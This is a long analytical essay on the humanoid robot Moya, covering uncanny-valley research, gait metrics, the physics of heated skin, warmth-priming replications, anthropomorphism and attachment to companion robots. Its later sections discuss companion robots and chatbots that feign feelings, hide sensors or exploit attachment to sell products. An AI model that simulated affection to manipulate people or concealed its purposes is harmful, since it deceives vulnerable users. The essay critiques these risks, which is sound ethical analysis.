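Moya's face may also affect how people judge its walk. Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues (2012), in *The thing that should not be*, studied this kind of effect using Repliee Q2, an android that copies a real woman's appearance. They filmed the android performing eight actions, such as waving and drinking from a cup. Then they removed as much of its skin and hair as they could, covered the rest, and filmed it making exactly the same movements. They also filmed the woman performing the actions.

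The woman looked and moved like a human, and the stripped robot looked and moved like a machine. Only the android looked human but moved like a machine. If mechanical movement alone were the problem, people should have responded the same way to the android and the stripped robot.

Twenty adults watched two-second clips in a brain scanner, and 19 of them provided usable data. Brain areas usually respond less when the same clip appears twice in a row, and the researchers measured this drop. They took a larger drop to mean that the first showing had produced a larger prediction error, which the repeat reduced. The clearest difference was in the anterior intraparietal sulcus, which connects the visual and motor parts of the network people use to follow others' actions.

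| Figure in the clip | Drop in signal, left side | Drop in signal, right side |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 0.81% | 0.93% |
| Woman | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| Stripped robot | 0.30% | 0.22% |

The researchers told participants beforehand which figures were robots, so doubt about what they were seeing is unlikely to explain the result. Violated expectations fit it much better.

However, the scans measured brain activity, not eeriness, and Saygin and colleagues wrote that they could not claim a causal link to the uncanny valley. Someone's brain can register an error without the person disliking what they see, as when people enjoy a magic trick. The study also lacked a fourth figure, a machine-like robot that moves like a human. If any mismatch between looks and movement produces the effect, that robot should produce it too. If it doesn't, the effect may be specific to things that look human.

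Later brain studies had similar findings. *Uncanny valley as a window into predictive processing in the social brain* (Urgen, Kutas and Saygin, 2018) reported evidence from electrical brain responses that predictions were being violated. *Subthalamic nucleus detects unnatural android movement* links detecting an android's unnatural movement to a small structure deep in the brain that also helps people control their own movements, so jerky movement might be jarring whatever the figure looks like.

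None of this work is about walking. Repliee Q2 can move only its head and upper body, and its eight actions included nodding and wiping a table. There is little evidence on gait. In the experiment with the robot WABIAN-2R, viewers found moderately humanlike movements the eeriest. *The Uncanny Valley Hypothesis and beyond* (Cheetham, 2017) introduces a collection that includes a study of how people perceive walks that depart from the normal, symmetrical pattern.

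DroidUp could adapt Saygin and colleagues' method at little cost by filming Moya walking with its skin on and again with the frame exposed, using the same motor commands, and asking viewers how eerie each version is. If they found only the version with skin eerie, the conflict between looks and movement would be the cause. If they found both equally eerie, DroidUp should work on the walk before the face. Removing the skin would make the robot lighter and could alter its gait, so the engineers would need to add weights.

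### What "92%" could mean

SlashGear noticed some stiffness in Moya's stride, although DroidUp claims its walk is 92% accurate. Both could be right, because a walk can closely match a human's on average and still be late or stiff at every step.

Suppose that DroidUp recorded the angle of Moya's knee throughout a stride and compared it with a person's. One common measure of similarity is correlation, which shows how closely two curves rise and fall together. If the human knee angle follows a smooth wave that repeats every P seconds, and Moya's knee makes the same movement but lags by τ seconds, the correlation is

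r = cos(2πτ/P)

Setting r to 0.92 gives τ ≈ 0.064P, a delay of about 70 milliseconds for a stride of 1.1 seconds. Moya's walk could look wrong if the knee lagged behind the hip by that much at every step, though nobody would notice if the whole body were equally late.

Correlation also ignores the size of a movement, so a knee that bends half as far as a human's, but at the right moments, would score 100% and look very stiff.

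DroidUp could instead have used the average error. If a human knee moves through 60° and Moya's knee angle is off by an average of 4.8°, the error is 8% of the range and the score is 92%. That average could come from a small, constant error or from a large one that occurs briefly in every stride.

| Invented fault in the knee | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bends half as far as a human's, at the right moments | Correlation | 100% |
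| Bends fully, but 70 milliseconds late | Correlation | 92% |
| Is off by 4.8° all the time | Average error | 92% |
| Is off by 30° for 0.18 seconds of each stride, and otherwise perfect | Average error | 92% |

Viewers might not notice the constant 4.8° error, but they would probably see the 30° error as a jerk. Real knees don't follow a perfect wave, and a full comparison would include many joints, so even more combinations of errors could produce the same score.

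DroidUp's claim was about walking posture, which suggests that the company compared body positions rather than timing. If its software matched each of Moya's poses to the most similar human pose, a walk at half speed could score as well as one at full speed.

The figure also needs a baseline for how closely people match each other, because they don't all walk alike. If two healthy adults typically match by 90% on DroidUp's measure, Moya is within the normal human range, but if they match by 99%, Moya's shortfall is eight times theirs. DroidUp could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing its formula, the joints it measured, and the scores of a few dozen people. Even then, only viewers' ratings could show whether a higher score makes the walk less eerie.

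### How warm silicone feels

The case for heating Moya's skin begins with ordinary physics. When a hand touches an object, the temperature where they meet settles between the two. How close it is to each depends on their thermal effusivity, a measure of how readily a material exchanges heat. Effusivity is e = √(kρc), where k is the material's thermal conductivity, ρ its density and c its specific heat. In the first moments of contact, the heat that the skin loses equals the heat that the object gains, so

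e₁(T₁ − T) = e₂(T − T₂)

and therefore

T = (e₁T₁ + e₂T₂)/(e₁ + e₂)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the starting temperatures of the skin and the object, and T is the contact temperature. *Material recognition based on thermal cues* (Ho, 2017) gives an effusivity of 1,170 for skin in standard units. For silicone, the value calculated from measurements in *Illusory Sense of Human Touch from a Warm and Soft Artificial Hand* (Cabibihan, Joshi and colleagues, 2015) is about 450 to 570, depending on the type. The general properties of silicone rubber in *Q*, NETZSCH's entry in a polymer database, give a slightly higher value of around 600 to 640. The examples below use 500 for silicone and assume that the visitor's skin is at 33 °C.

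| What the visitor touches | Effusivity | Contact temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at 22 °C | 24,000 | 22.5 °C |
| Glass at 22 °C | 1,500 | 26.8 °C |
| Silicone at 22 °C | 500 | 29.7 °C |
| Foam at 22 °C | 220 | 31.3 °C |
| Silicone at 34 °C | 500 | 33.3 °C |

Unheated silicone would cool the visitor's skin by about 3 °C, a noticeable drop but much smaller than the 10 °C drop from aluminium. Heating the silicone prevents almost all of this cooling. People are well equipped to detect the difference, since *How the Skin Thickness and Thermal Contact Resistance Influence Thermal Tactile Perception* reports that cold receptors in the skin outnumber warm ones by up to 30 to 1.

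The formula is an approximation for roughly the first three seconds of contact. It ignores blood flow, which rewarms the skin, and the tiny gaps between the two surfaces, which slow the exchange of heat. Unheated silicone would gradually warm up in someone's grip, so heating should make the most difference at first touch, and more in a handshake than in holding hands for a long time.

It is harder to tell whether DroidUp chose the right temperature. Cabibihan and colleagues measured people's fingertips in a room at 21 °C and found an average of 29 °C after ten minutes. Two people's skin has about the same effusivity, so if a fingertip at 29 °C touched skin at 33 °C, the contact temperature would be about 31 °C. If it touched Moya's silicone at 34 °C, the contact temperature would be about 30.5 °C, so the two should feel much alike. But when the researchers asked 165 people to choose the most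 humanlike of 16 silicone samples, 45% chose one at 27 °C and 31% chose one at 32 °C. The average of the most popular choices was 28.4 °C, well below Moya's range of 32 to 36 °C, so DroidUp may have made the hands too warm. The participants were young and the room was cool, so a warmer setting might suit other people or parts of the body.

### Whether warmth makes people feel closer

New Atlas said that many studies link warm touch to kinship, but it named none of them. The best-known research on the subject is Williams and Bargh's *Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* (2008). In one of their experiments, 41 people briefly held a cup of hot or iced coffee and then judged a person from a description. Those who had held the hot cup thought the person was more generous and caring.

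In the other experiment, people evaluated a hot or cold therapeutic pack and then chose a reward for themselves or for a friend. Of those who held the cold pack, 75% chose the reward for themselves, compared with 46% of those who held the hot one. That is a very large effect for such brief contact, and the experiment included only 50 people.

In *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"* (2014), Lynott, Corker and colleagues repeated the second experiment at three sites with 861 people. They published their plan in advance and arranged the boxes so that the researchers didn't know which pack each participant was holding.

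| Experiment | Chose the reward for themselves after a hot pack | After a cold pack |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and Bargh | 46% | 75% |
| Kenyon College, US | 51% | 40% |
| Michigan State University, US | 53% | 52% |
| University of Manchester, UK | 67% | 61% |

At all three sites, slightly more people were selfish after holding the hot pack, the opposite of the original result. The combined difference was small enough to be due to chance. In *Improving Psychological Science Requires Theory, Data, and Caution*, Williams later called the replication competently executed and said it had probably improved on the original method.

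Later studies haven't reproduced the coffee experiment's result either. Chabris, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, repeated both experiments with 128 and 177 people. They found correlations of −0.03 and 0.02 between warmth and the outcome, compared with 0.28 and 0.31 in the original experiments. Koppang, Harem and colleagues (2024), in *Physical and social warmth*, gave 127 students in California and Norway a cup of hot tea or iced water and found no overall effect on how they judged a stranger. Some students had already read about the original finding, but that made no clear difference.

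A few related findings have held up better. In *Physical Warmth and Perceptual Focus*, Schilder, IJzerman and Denissen (2014) replicated their own laboratory's finding that physical warmth made people pay more attention to the relations between things, though this is very different from feeling kinship with a robot. Koppang and colleagues describe a diary study in which 235 people rated themselves as friendlier on days when they felt physically warmer, but their mood could have affected both answers.

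Many studies connect physical and social warmth, as New Atlas said, but it was too confident in them. The best-known experimental effects disappeared in larger, more careful studies. Participants in these experiments held cups and packs, not another person's hand, so the failed replications don't show that people would be indifferent to a robot's warmth. Experiments with heated robots are more relevant.

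### Comfort for some and discomfort for others

Experiments with robots provide more evidence for the benefits of warmth. *Soft is Safe* (2025), a review of research on soft robots, reports that physical warmth in a robot increased feelings of trust and friendship. It also describes an experiment in which researchers used a special outfit to present PR2, a large two-armed robot, as hard and cold, soft and cold, or soft and warm. PR2 looks nothing like a human, so these results may not carry over to an android.

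Cabibihan and colleagues tested something closer to Moya's hand. They made a soft silicone copy of a man's right hand, with artificial bones inside, and touched people's arms with warm artificial hands and human ones. Participants couldn't see which hand was touching them, and they often couldn't tell the difference when the artificial hand was warm and soft. But a visitor to Moya's showroom would see the robot while feeling its warm hand, which could be reassuring or strange.

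A more recent experiment suggests that warmth may make a robot feel more lifelike without making it more comfortable to touch. Borgstedt, Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted a heating pad to PARO, a furry robot seal that care homes use as a companion (*Design and Integration of Thermal and Vibrotactile Feedback for Lifelike Touch*, 2025). Twenty junior researchers each held it on their lap for five minutes at each of four temperatures.

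At 35 to 36 °C, participants gave PARO 3.90 out of 5 for having a body temperature like a real animal's, compared with 2.90 when it was unheated at 28 °C. Their comfort ratings were almost the same, at 4.30 and 4.25. At 40 to 43 °C, realism fell to 2.95 and comfort to 3.65, although the differences in comfort could be due to chance. The researchers always tested the temperatures from lowest to highest because the pad cooled slowly, so boredom or familiarity may have affected the later ratings.

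Most people would be happy for a toy seal to feel more lifelike, but the same change could be unwelcome in an android, which may already seem too lifelike. This is an inference, since nobody in the experiment touched an android, but it suggests that the success with PARO might not carry over to Moya.

The four explanations also lead to different predictions about warmth. If Moya reminds people of a corpse, heating it should make it less disturbing, because dead bodies are cold. Heating should also reduce the kind of mismatch found in Mori's cold prosthetic hand. Neither explanation accounts for SlashGear's suggestion that the heating might be the most unsettling part of Moya.

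Violated expectations can explain why people react differently to Moya's warm skin, because they may expect different things. Someone who responds mainly to Moya's face will expect a warm hand and find a cold one jarring. Someone who thinks of Moya mainly as a machine will expect it to be at room temperature, or warm only where the motors are, and may be startled by skin that feels alive. DroidUp's heating would help the first person and disturb the second, which may be why New Atlas and SlashGear disagreed.

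An average can hide such a split. If heating makes 50 people one point more comfortable and another 50 one point less comfortable, the average change is zero even though heating affected everyone. Researchers should let each person touch both a heated and an unheated hand and report how many prefer each. There is some evidence that tastes vary widely. Borgstedt and colleagues note that in earlier work with a heated and cooled PARO, most people preferred 32 or 34 °C, but individual preferences ranged from 4 °C to 36 °C.

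DroidUp could test whether seeing Moya changes how its warmth feels by hiding the robot behind a screen for half of the participants. If people liked the heated hand when the robot was hidden but disliked it when they could see the robot, the cause would be the sight of Moya, or knowing that the hand belonged to it, rather than temperature alone.

Expectations can also change with experience. Katharina Kühne of the University of Potsdam, who published a theoretical analysis with two colleagues in *Science Robotics*, told idw in November 2026 that greater human likeness can backfire when a robot fails to meet users' expectations. She said moderately humanlike features tend to produce the most positive reactions, and that repeated encounters shape whether people find a robot trustworthy or eerie. A care-home resident who shook Moya's hand every morning would soon expect it to be warm, and might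 stop finding it strange or might keep disliking it. DroidUp would therefore be wise to let users turn the heating down.

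## Seeing a mind in the robot and growing attached to it

A care-home resident who shakes Moya's hand every morning may start to feel that the robot has a mind. DroidUp hopes for something like this, since it sells Moya as a companion, but the impression of a mind may also be part of what makes the robot eerie. Research on both effects has used other robots. Those that people have lived with for months are mostly small and look like animals, toys or lamps, so any conclusion about a life-sized android is partly guesswork.

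### Three reasons to imagine a mind

Some people anthropomorphise far more than others, and the same person does it more at some times than at others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains this with three factors. People know more about humans than about anything else, and they apply that knowledge to whatever seems similar enough. They also want to predict what the things around them will do, and imagining that a thing has intentions is a quick way to guess. Finally, people need company, and those who lack it are more inclined to find it in pets, gods or machines.

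*Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, Deska and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that supports the second factor. People watched a video of two dogs and ascribed more human qualities to the less predictable one. For the third factor, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) cites evidence that people who felt cut off from others were more likely to describe their pets as thoughtful and sympathetic.

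Moya's eye contact could work through all three. Eyes are a familiar human feature, a gaze can help people predict what someone will do next, and a lonely person may welcome being looked at. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, reports two experiments by Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster. In the first, 200 adults rated computer-generated pictures of humanoid robots with and without eyes, and judged those with eyes more capable of self-control and of feeling emotions such as fear. In the second, 100 other people quickly sorted pictures and words, and they too associated eyes with both abilities. The researchers had made the eyeless robots by deleting the eyes, so some participants may have judged those robots less capable because their faces looked damaged. The pictures also couldn't show a moving gaze.

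Movement probably adds to the effect. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* found that people interpreted eye contact from a robot as an attempt to communicate about as often as eye contact from a human, at least when the robot's eyes resembled human ones. A visitor may therefore feel that Moya is addressing them when its software is only tracking a face.

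There is less evidence about names and pronouns. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley found that people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more if it had a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice than if it had none of these features. They didn't test the features separately, so the effect of the name alone is unclear. Crowell and colleagues cite a study in which people more readily attributed a human mind to a robot they believed shared their gender, so calling a robot "she" might affect women and men differently.

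The pronoun could be a result of anthropomorphism as well as a cause. A writer who already sees a woman in Moya will write "she", and readers then picture a woman before they watch the video. eWeek put "her" in quotation marks when it described Moya's conversations, which suggests that its writer hadn't quite decided on the pronoun. The words for "he", "she" and "it" sound the same in spoken Chinese, so a narrator doesn't have to choose. Researchers could test the pronoun's effect by giving some people an article that uses "she" and others the same article with "it", then asking them whether Moya can feel pain.

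A humanlike body does not always make people see more of a mind. Crowell and colleagues showed 99 students a video of someone talking to either the humanoid robot NAO or PeopleBot, a wheeled machine with speakers and grippers. The students ascribed more human traits to PeopleBot. The researchers suspected that NAO looked like a toy because it is less than 60 centimetres tall. That explanation wouldn't apply to Moya. In *Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024), 42 people played games against a human, two kinds of robot and a computer program. They saw more of a mind in the more humanlike opponents, but an exploratory analysis suggested that how social an opponent seemed mattered at least as much.

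What people have heard about a robot also affects how they read its face. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* describes an experiment in which participants learned something good, bad or neutral about a robot before judging its expression. Those who heard something bad, such as that the robot reported children to the secret police, saw a more negative expression on an objectively neutral face. Readers who first saw Moya under a headline with the word "creepy" may likewise have seen coldness in a blank look.

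### Unease at a machine that seems to feel

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argued that humanlike robots are unnerving because they appear to have feelings. They distinguished agency, the capacity to plan and exercise self-control, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. People accept that machines have some agency but believe they fundamentally lack experience, and an expressive face contradicts that belief. This is the violated-expectation explanation applied to the robot's mind instead of its movement.

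In the first experiment, 120 people watched 12 seconds of Kaspar, a child-sized robot. Some saw its face and others saw only the wiring at the back of its head. In the second, 45 people read about a computer that was merely powerful, could plan, or could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In the third, 44 people read about a man who was normal, couldn't plan, or couldn't feel. Everyone rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

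| What participants saw or read about | Average unease |
|---|---|
| Kaspar from behind | 1.32 |
| Kaspar with its face visible | 1.77 |
| Ordinary powerful computer | 1.22 |
| Computer that can plan | 1.36 |
| Computer that can feel | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 1.88 |
| Man who cannot plan | 1.98 |
| Man who cannot feel | 2.88 |

Participants were troubled by the idea of a machine that feels, even when the machine was a computer with no face. But they may have been uneasy for a different reason from the one Gray and Wegner gave. Someone who reads that a computer is hungry and afraid might worry about its suffering, which is closer to sympathy than to revulsion.

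The evidence from Kaspar is weaker. Participants who saw Kaspar's face thought it was more capable of feeling, and those who thought so were more uneasy. But a rough calculation from the published averages and correlations suggests that this impression accounts for only about a third of the difference in unease between the two videos. The rest must come from something else about the face. Average unease was also low in both groups, so the experiment shows only that a face can make people slightly more uneasy.

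Later experiments support part of the theory. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) gave people online descriptions of a new generation of robots. They found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan, as Gray and Wegner would predict. But they also found the robot that could plan eerier than one described as a simple tool, so agency is more unsettling than the earlier results suggested. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, review an experiment in which people found empathic virtual characters eerier when they believed an AI, not a person, was controlling them, even though the characters looked equally human in both cases.

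The same review describes a meta-analysis that casts serious doubt on applying the theory to Moya. Appearance often affected eeriness more than descriptions of the robot's feelings did, and those descriptions had a negligible effect when participants could also see the robot. Nearly everyone who reacted to Moya saw a picture or a video, so their unease on first viewing probably owed more to the eyes and skin than to DroidUp's talk of emotion. Once people can talk with Moya, what it says about itself may matter more.

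Signs of weakness may also make a robot more likeable. In *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, researchers showed people a robot in a harmful situation. Viewers felt empathy for it, which made them like it more, although the scene also had a separate negative effect. Culture may matter too, since Castelo and Sarvary's emotional Pepper made only the Americans less comfortable. Gray and Wegner tested people in one American city, and the belief that machines can't or shouldn't feel may be weaker in some places than they assumed.

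### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues), published in *Science Robotics* in July 2026, reports an experiment on how people respond when a robot behaves like a social partner and then becomes a bad one. The experiment measured people's brain activity, hormones, stated trust and decisions while they talked to a robot face to face.

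In the study described in Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. For the rest, it followed the same script but stayed motionless.

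Each participant had three interactions with the robot Pepper. They began with a four-minute chat about a subject such as travel or superpowers. Participants then imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three objects, and Pepper then argued for a different one. Next, they ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change the order. Pepper made sense in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked participants to repeat themselves.

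A forehead sensor tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain, which rise with activity. The researchers took saliva samples three times to measure oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding. They asked about trust after every interaction and counted how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

Pepper's mistakes reduced trust in both its expressive and motionless versions, and its influence over decisions fell by more than half. With the expressive version, activity also rose in two brain regions that help people notice broken norms and work out what others intend. Participants in whom these regions worked together more closely had higher oxytocin, which was linked to lower trust and, in turn, less influence. This pattern did not appear with the motionless version.

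Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, interpret this to mean that people treated the still robot's mistakes as malfunctions and the expressive robot's as bad manners. On that view, oxytocin was a sign of vigilance, not affection. This reading is reasonable, but nobody changed people's oxytocin levels to test whether their trust would change too. Something else, such as irritation at being interrupted, could have separately raised oxytocin and reduced trust.

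There is good evidence that people lose trust in a robot that makes mistakes, but whether they lose more trust in an expressive robot than in a still one is less clear and needs another experiment. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive Pepper. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply with both robots, and that they differed in whether lost trust affected what people did. Ayaz and colleagues write that expressiveness changed how participants' brains handled the mistakes.

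The small groups are another reason for caution. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the correlation between oxytocin and trust were 0.45 in one group and 0.30 in the other, only the first would be significant, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Drexel University quotes Krueger calling the analysis of the chain exploratory. In the main procedure, the faulty conversation always came last, when participants were most likely to be tired. Topoglu and colleagues tested a different order to check for this and found small effects in the same direction.

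All the participants were young men, and Pepper has a plastic face that can't smile. If the result does extend to androids, DroidUp has chosen a demanding design, because Moya's gaze and small expressions invite people to judge it as they would a person. A visitor it interrupts may feel snubbed, not just annoyed as they would be with a ticket machine. Ayaz and colleagues plan to test whether a robot can regain trust by apologising.

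### How much human likeness is enough

The second *Science Robotics* article, *Through human eyes*, is the theoretical analysis in which Kühne, Zhou and Fischer favour a moderate amount of human likeness. According to idw, they argue that what a robot can do, how safe it is and whether it meets people's needs don't fully explain whether people accept it. People also judge a robot by its voice, touch, movement and social behaviour, much as they judge one another. The researchers attribute this mainly to anthropomorphism, which they think also tempts developers to keep adding human features. Kühne warned that this can backfire if the robot doesn't meet the expectations it raises.

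The warning fits the Pepper experiment, but "moderate" is hard to apply. In Mathur and colleagues' ratings of 182 faces, the most disliked were about 38% of the way from fully mechanical to fully human, which many designers would call moderate. In Mara and colleagues' meta-analysis, liking levelled off at about three-quarters of the scale. A designer who aimed for the middle could do well or badly depending on which measure was right.

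More practically, Phillips and de Visser advise choosing human features one at a time. They cite research in which people inferred feelings and moral understanding from a robot's face, but physical abilities from its arms, legs and hands. A hospital could therefore use a robot with capable hands and a plain face, so that patients don't assume it can make moral decisions. Moya's design does the reverse. Its face suggests a great deal of understanding, and DroidUp has published far less about what its hands can do.

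### How attachment could develop

A person who is attached to a robot seeks it out and is distressed to lose it, which goes beyond liking it or imagining that it has a mind. No single study has followed people through the whole process of becoming attached, but there is evidence on its likely stages, beginning with repeated contact.

ElliQ is a tabletop companion for older people, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It has a screen and a lamp-like head that turns and lights up, and it starts conversations itself. New York State's Office for the Aging began distributing more than 800 units in 2022. The following year it reported that people were using ElliQ more than 30 times a day and announced a "95% reduction in loneliness". This probably means that 95% of users said they felt less lonely, since a 95% fall in loneliness itself would be extraordinary. There was no comparison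 group, and people who disliked the device could return it. Still, 30 uses a day is a lot for a novelty, and it gives people many chances to grow attached to the device.

The evidence on PARO, the robot seal, is better because it includes randomised trials. Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013), in *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, followed 40 residents of a New Zealand care facility for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell among those who spent time with PARO compared with those who did the usual activities.

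People evidently also pay more attention to a robot that responds. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities, which compared a working PARO seal, a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and usual care. Residents given the working seal talked to it and looked at it more than those given the switched-off one. The working seal improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but no more than the switched-off seal, so some of the comfort may come from having something soft to hold.

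People can also respond socially to a machine without a body. *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* studied older people living alone with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Those who greeted it more often became less lonely over four weeks, whereas being polite to it or asking it questions made no clear difference. Judging by the reported statistics, the analysis appears to have included only 16 people, and the model used six variables to explain their loneliness, so the result could easily be a coincidence. People may also greet Alexa more often when they already feel better.

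Confiding in the robot could deepen people's attachment to it. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) had 39 people talk to the robot Pepper by video call ten times over five weeks. Over time, they spoke to it for longer, found it more comforting and reported feeling less lonely. Everyone in the study talked to Pepper, so some of the improvement might have come from regularly describing their lives, which they could also do in a diary.

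A machine can also appear to confide in people. Jang and colleagues gave 193 students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor on a screen. The counsellor looked either human or mechanical, and it revealed nothing about itself, a little, or deep emotions. With the mechanical-looking counsellor, students felt closest when it revealed a little and less close when it revealed deep emotions. With the human-looking one, they generally felt closer the more it revealed. The students did not consider the deeper disclosures more inappropriate.

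If this applies to robots, Moya's face could make it more persuasive when it talks about feelings it doesn't have. A claim to be lonely would sound odd from a metal robot but would match Moya's appearance. DroidUp could avoid the problem by programming Moya to listen without claiming to have feelings. Conversations with it would then be less intimate, and the company has a commercial reason not to make that change.

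### Reliance and what loneliness figures cannot show

Reliance is the stage at which someone starts turning to the robot instead of other people, or can't easily cope without it. Few robots have been in homes long enough to study this, so the best evidence comes from chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants largely chose how much to use it, so these links with heavy use are only correlations.

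The same difficulty affects a much larger Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion also had a friend.

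The three-factor theory predicts that lonely people will seek out AI companions, so users could be lonelier than non-users whether the companions cause loneliness, relieve it or do neither. Suppose that 20% of young people are lonely, and that half of them use an AI companion, as do about 29% of everyone else. A third of young people would then be users. Even if the companions had no effect on loneliness, 30% of users would be lonely, compared with 15% of non-users. If the companions had ended the loneliness of a third of the lonely users, 20% of users would still be lonely, compared with the same 15% of non-users.

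Experiments that assign people to a companion avoid this problem, and some have shown short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and the benefit recurred over a week of daily use. A week is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends. A useful trial of Moya would last at least a year and record both how lonely residents felt and how often they saw family and other people.

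### Losing a robot

The clearest case of loss involves Moxie, a small blue robot for children aged about 5 to 10. Its American maker, Embodied, sold it for $799 as a companion that would help children with social and emotional skills. In December 2024 the company announced that a funding round had collapsed and that it was closing. Moxie relied on Embodied's servers to hold a conversation, so families faced losing a working robot. Parents posted videos of their children crying at the news, and the company supplied a letter to help explain it. Embodied later released software that let technically capable owners run the robot from a computer at home.

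These videos show that some children were distressed, but we can't tell from them how many were or for how long. Parents had little reason to film children who weren't upset. Adults can also mourn robots, and a temple in Japan has held funerals for hundreds of Aibo robot dogs that Sony had stopped repairing. Neither Moxie nor Aibo looks human, so people don't need a realistic face or warm skin to grow attached to a robot.

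People can also lose a human carer or a pet, but with Moxie, thousands of relationships ended at once because of one company's finances. A robot can also change without disappearing. DroidUp can alter Moya's face and apparent sex, and it replaced the launch version within five months. A resident with dementia might not recognise a familiar companion after such an upgrade. A care home that buys Moya should ask which functions work without DroidUp's servers and whether it can refuse a change of face or voice.

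### The dispute over simulated affection

Philosophers and researchers were arguing about such bonds long before Moya. In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2012), the roboticist Matthias Scheutz pointed out that people grow fond even of machines that do nothing to encourage it. Owners name their robot vacuum cleaners and tidy up for them. A robot designed to win affection would have much more power over people, which its manufacturer could use to sell them things. Scheutz suggested that robots might keep signalling that they have no feelings, like the warnings on cigarette packets, but he doubted that this would be enough.

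Reminding people that Moya is a machine may not stop them from growing attached to it. In *Empathy and Dyspathy with Androids*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn notes that people feel empathy for androids even though they know androids feel nothing. She explains this empathy through perception, which is why knowledge may not stop it. People cry at films for much the same reason. A reminder would correct a false belief, but many attached users will already know that Moya is a machine.

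Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, worries less about false beliefs than about what people learn to settle for. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes Miriam, a 72-year-old woman in a nursing home whose son had broken off contact. Miriam decided that her PARO was sad too, and stroked it to comfort it. She was calmer afterwards, so people around her could see the session as a success. Turkle found it troubling because Miriam was telling her story to something that could not understand it, while the people who could have understood were free to step back. A companion that makes no demands might also make people less patient with their friends' demands.

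Amanda and Noel Sharkey discussed deception in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), along with the risk that older people would lose human contact, privacy and control. In a later article, *We Need to Talk about Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), they argued that deception can occur without anyone intending it. In their view, a person is deceived if a robot's appearance leads them to believe that it cares about them, and what matters is whether they come to harm. The Sharkeys still accepted that a care robot could help an older person stay independent or give them something to talk about with others.

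The philosopher John Danaher defends the opposite view in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He argues that people can never inspect a friend's inner life and have to judge it by the friend's behavior. If a robot consistently behaved like a good friend, he reasons, people would have no better reason to deny the friendship than they have with a human. He adds that even a lesser kind of friendship with a robot could be worth having alongside human ones.

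His argument is strongest against the claim that robot friendship is impossible in principle, and much weaker as a defence of Moya. People can consider more than the robot's behaviour, because they also know that a company designed it to seem caring and may profit if it succeeds. We discount a salesperson's warmth for the same reason. No one has shown that Moya can behave as a good friend does for an afternoon, let alone for years.

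Danaher accepts that some robot deception is serious, and in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) he is most critical of robots that hide an ability or purpose. By his account, it would matter little that Moya's smile has no feeling behind it, as long as the robot kept acting as the smile led people to expect, but it would matter a great deal if Moya looked away politely while another sensor kept recording. Scheutz's worry about hidden selling also concerns a hidden purpose, so the two sides agree more than they first appear to.

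Their remaining disagreement depends partly on what would happen without the robot. For a resident whom nobody visits, an hour with a responsive machine may be better than an hour alone, and withholding it because the affection is one-sided would be harsh. People already love dead relatives and fictional characters who can't love them back. But Moya costs about $173,000, and a care home could realistically cut an activities worker's hours to pay for it. Its residents would then lose human company in exchange for a simulation, and Turkle's objection would apply in full, even if every resident said they liked the robot.

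The case for companion robots is therefore strongest when they add to human contact. Staff could use Moya to start a conversation between residents, as they might with a dog. The case is weakest when a child or a person with dementia can't understand what the robot is, has no say over its removal, and sees fewer people because of it. Most of the evidence concerns whether users feel better, so it can't show whether the people around them are doing less for them.

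### Whether eeriness protects people

People may not become attached to Moya if its flaws repel them, which could reassure its critics. *Will you accept a virtual human as a friend* offers a little support for this, citing research by Shin, Song and Chock in which eeriness affected people's decisions about virtual humans. Someone who finds Moya unpleasant at first may avoid it afterwards, and attachment can't develop without repeated contact.

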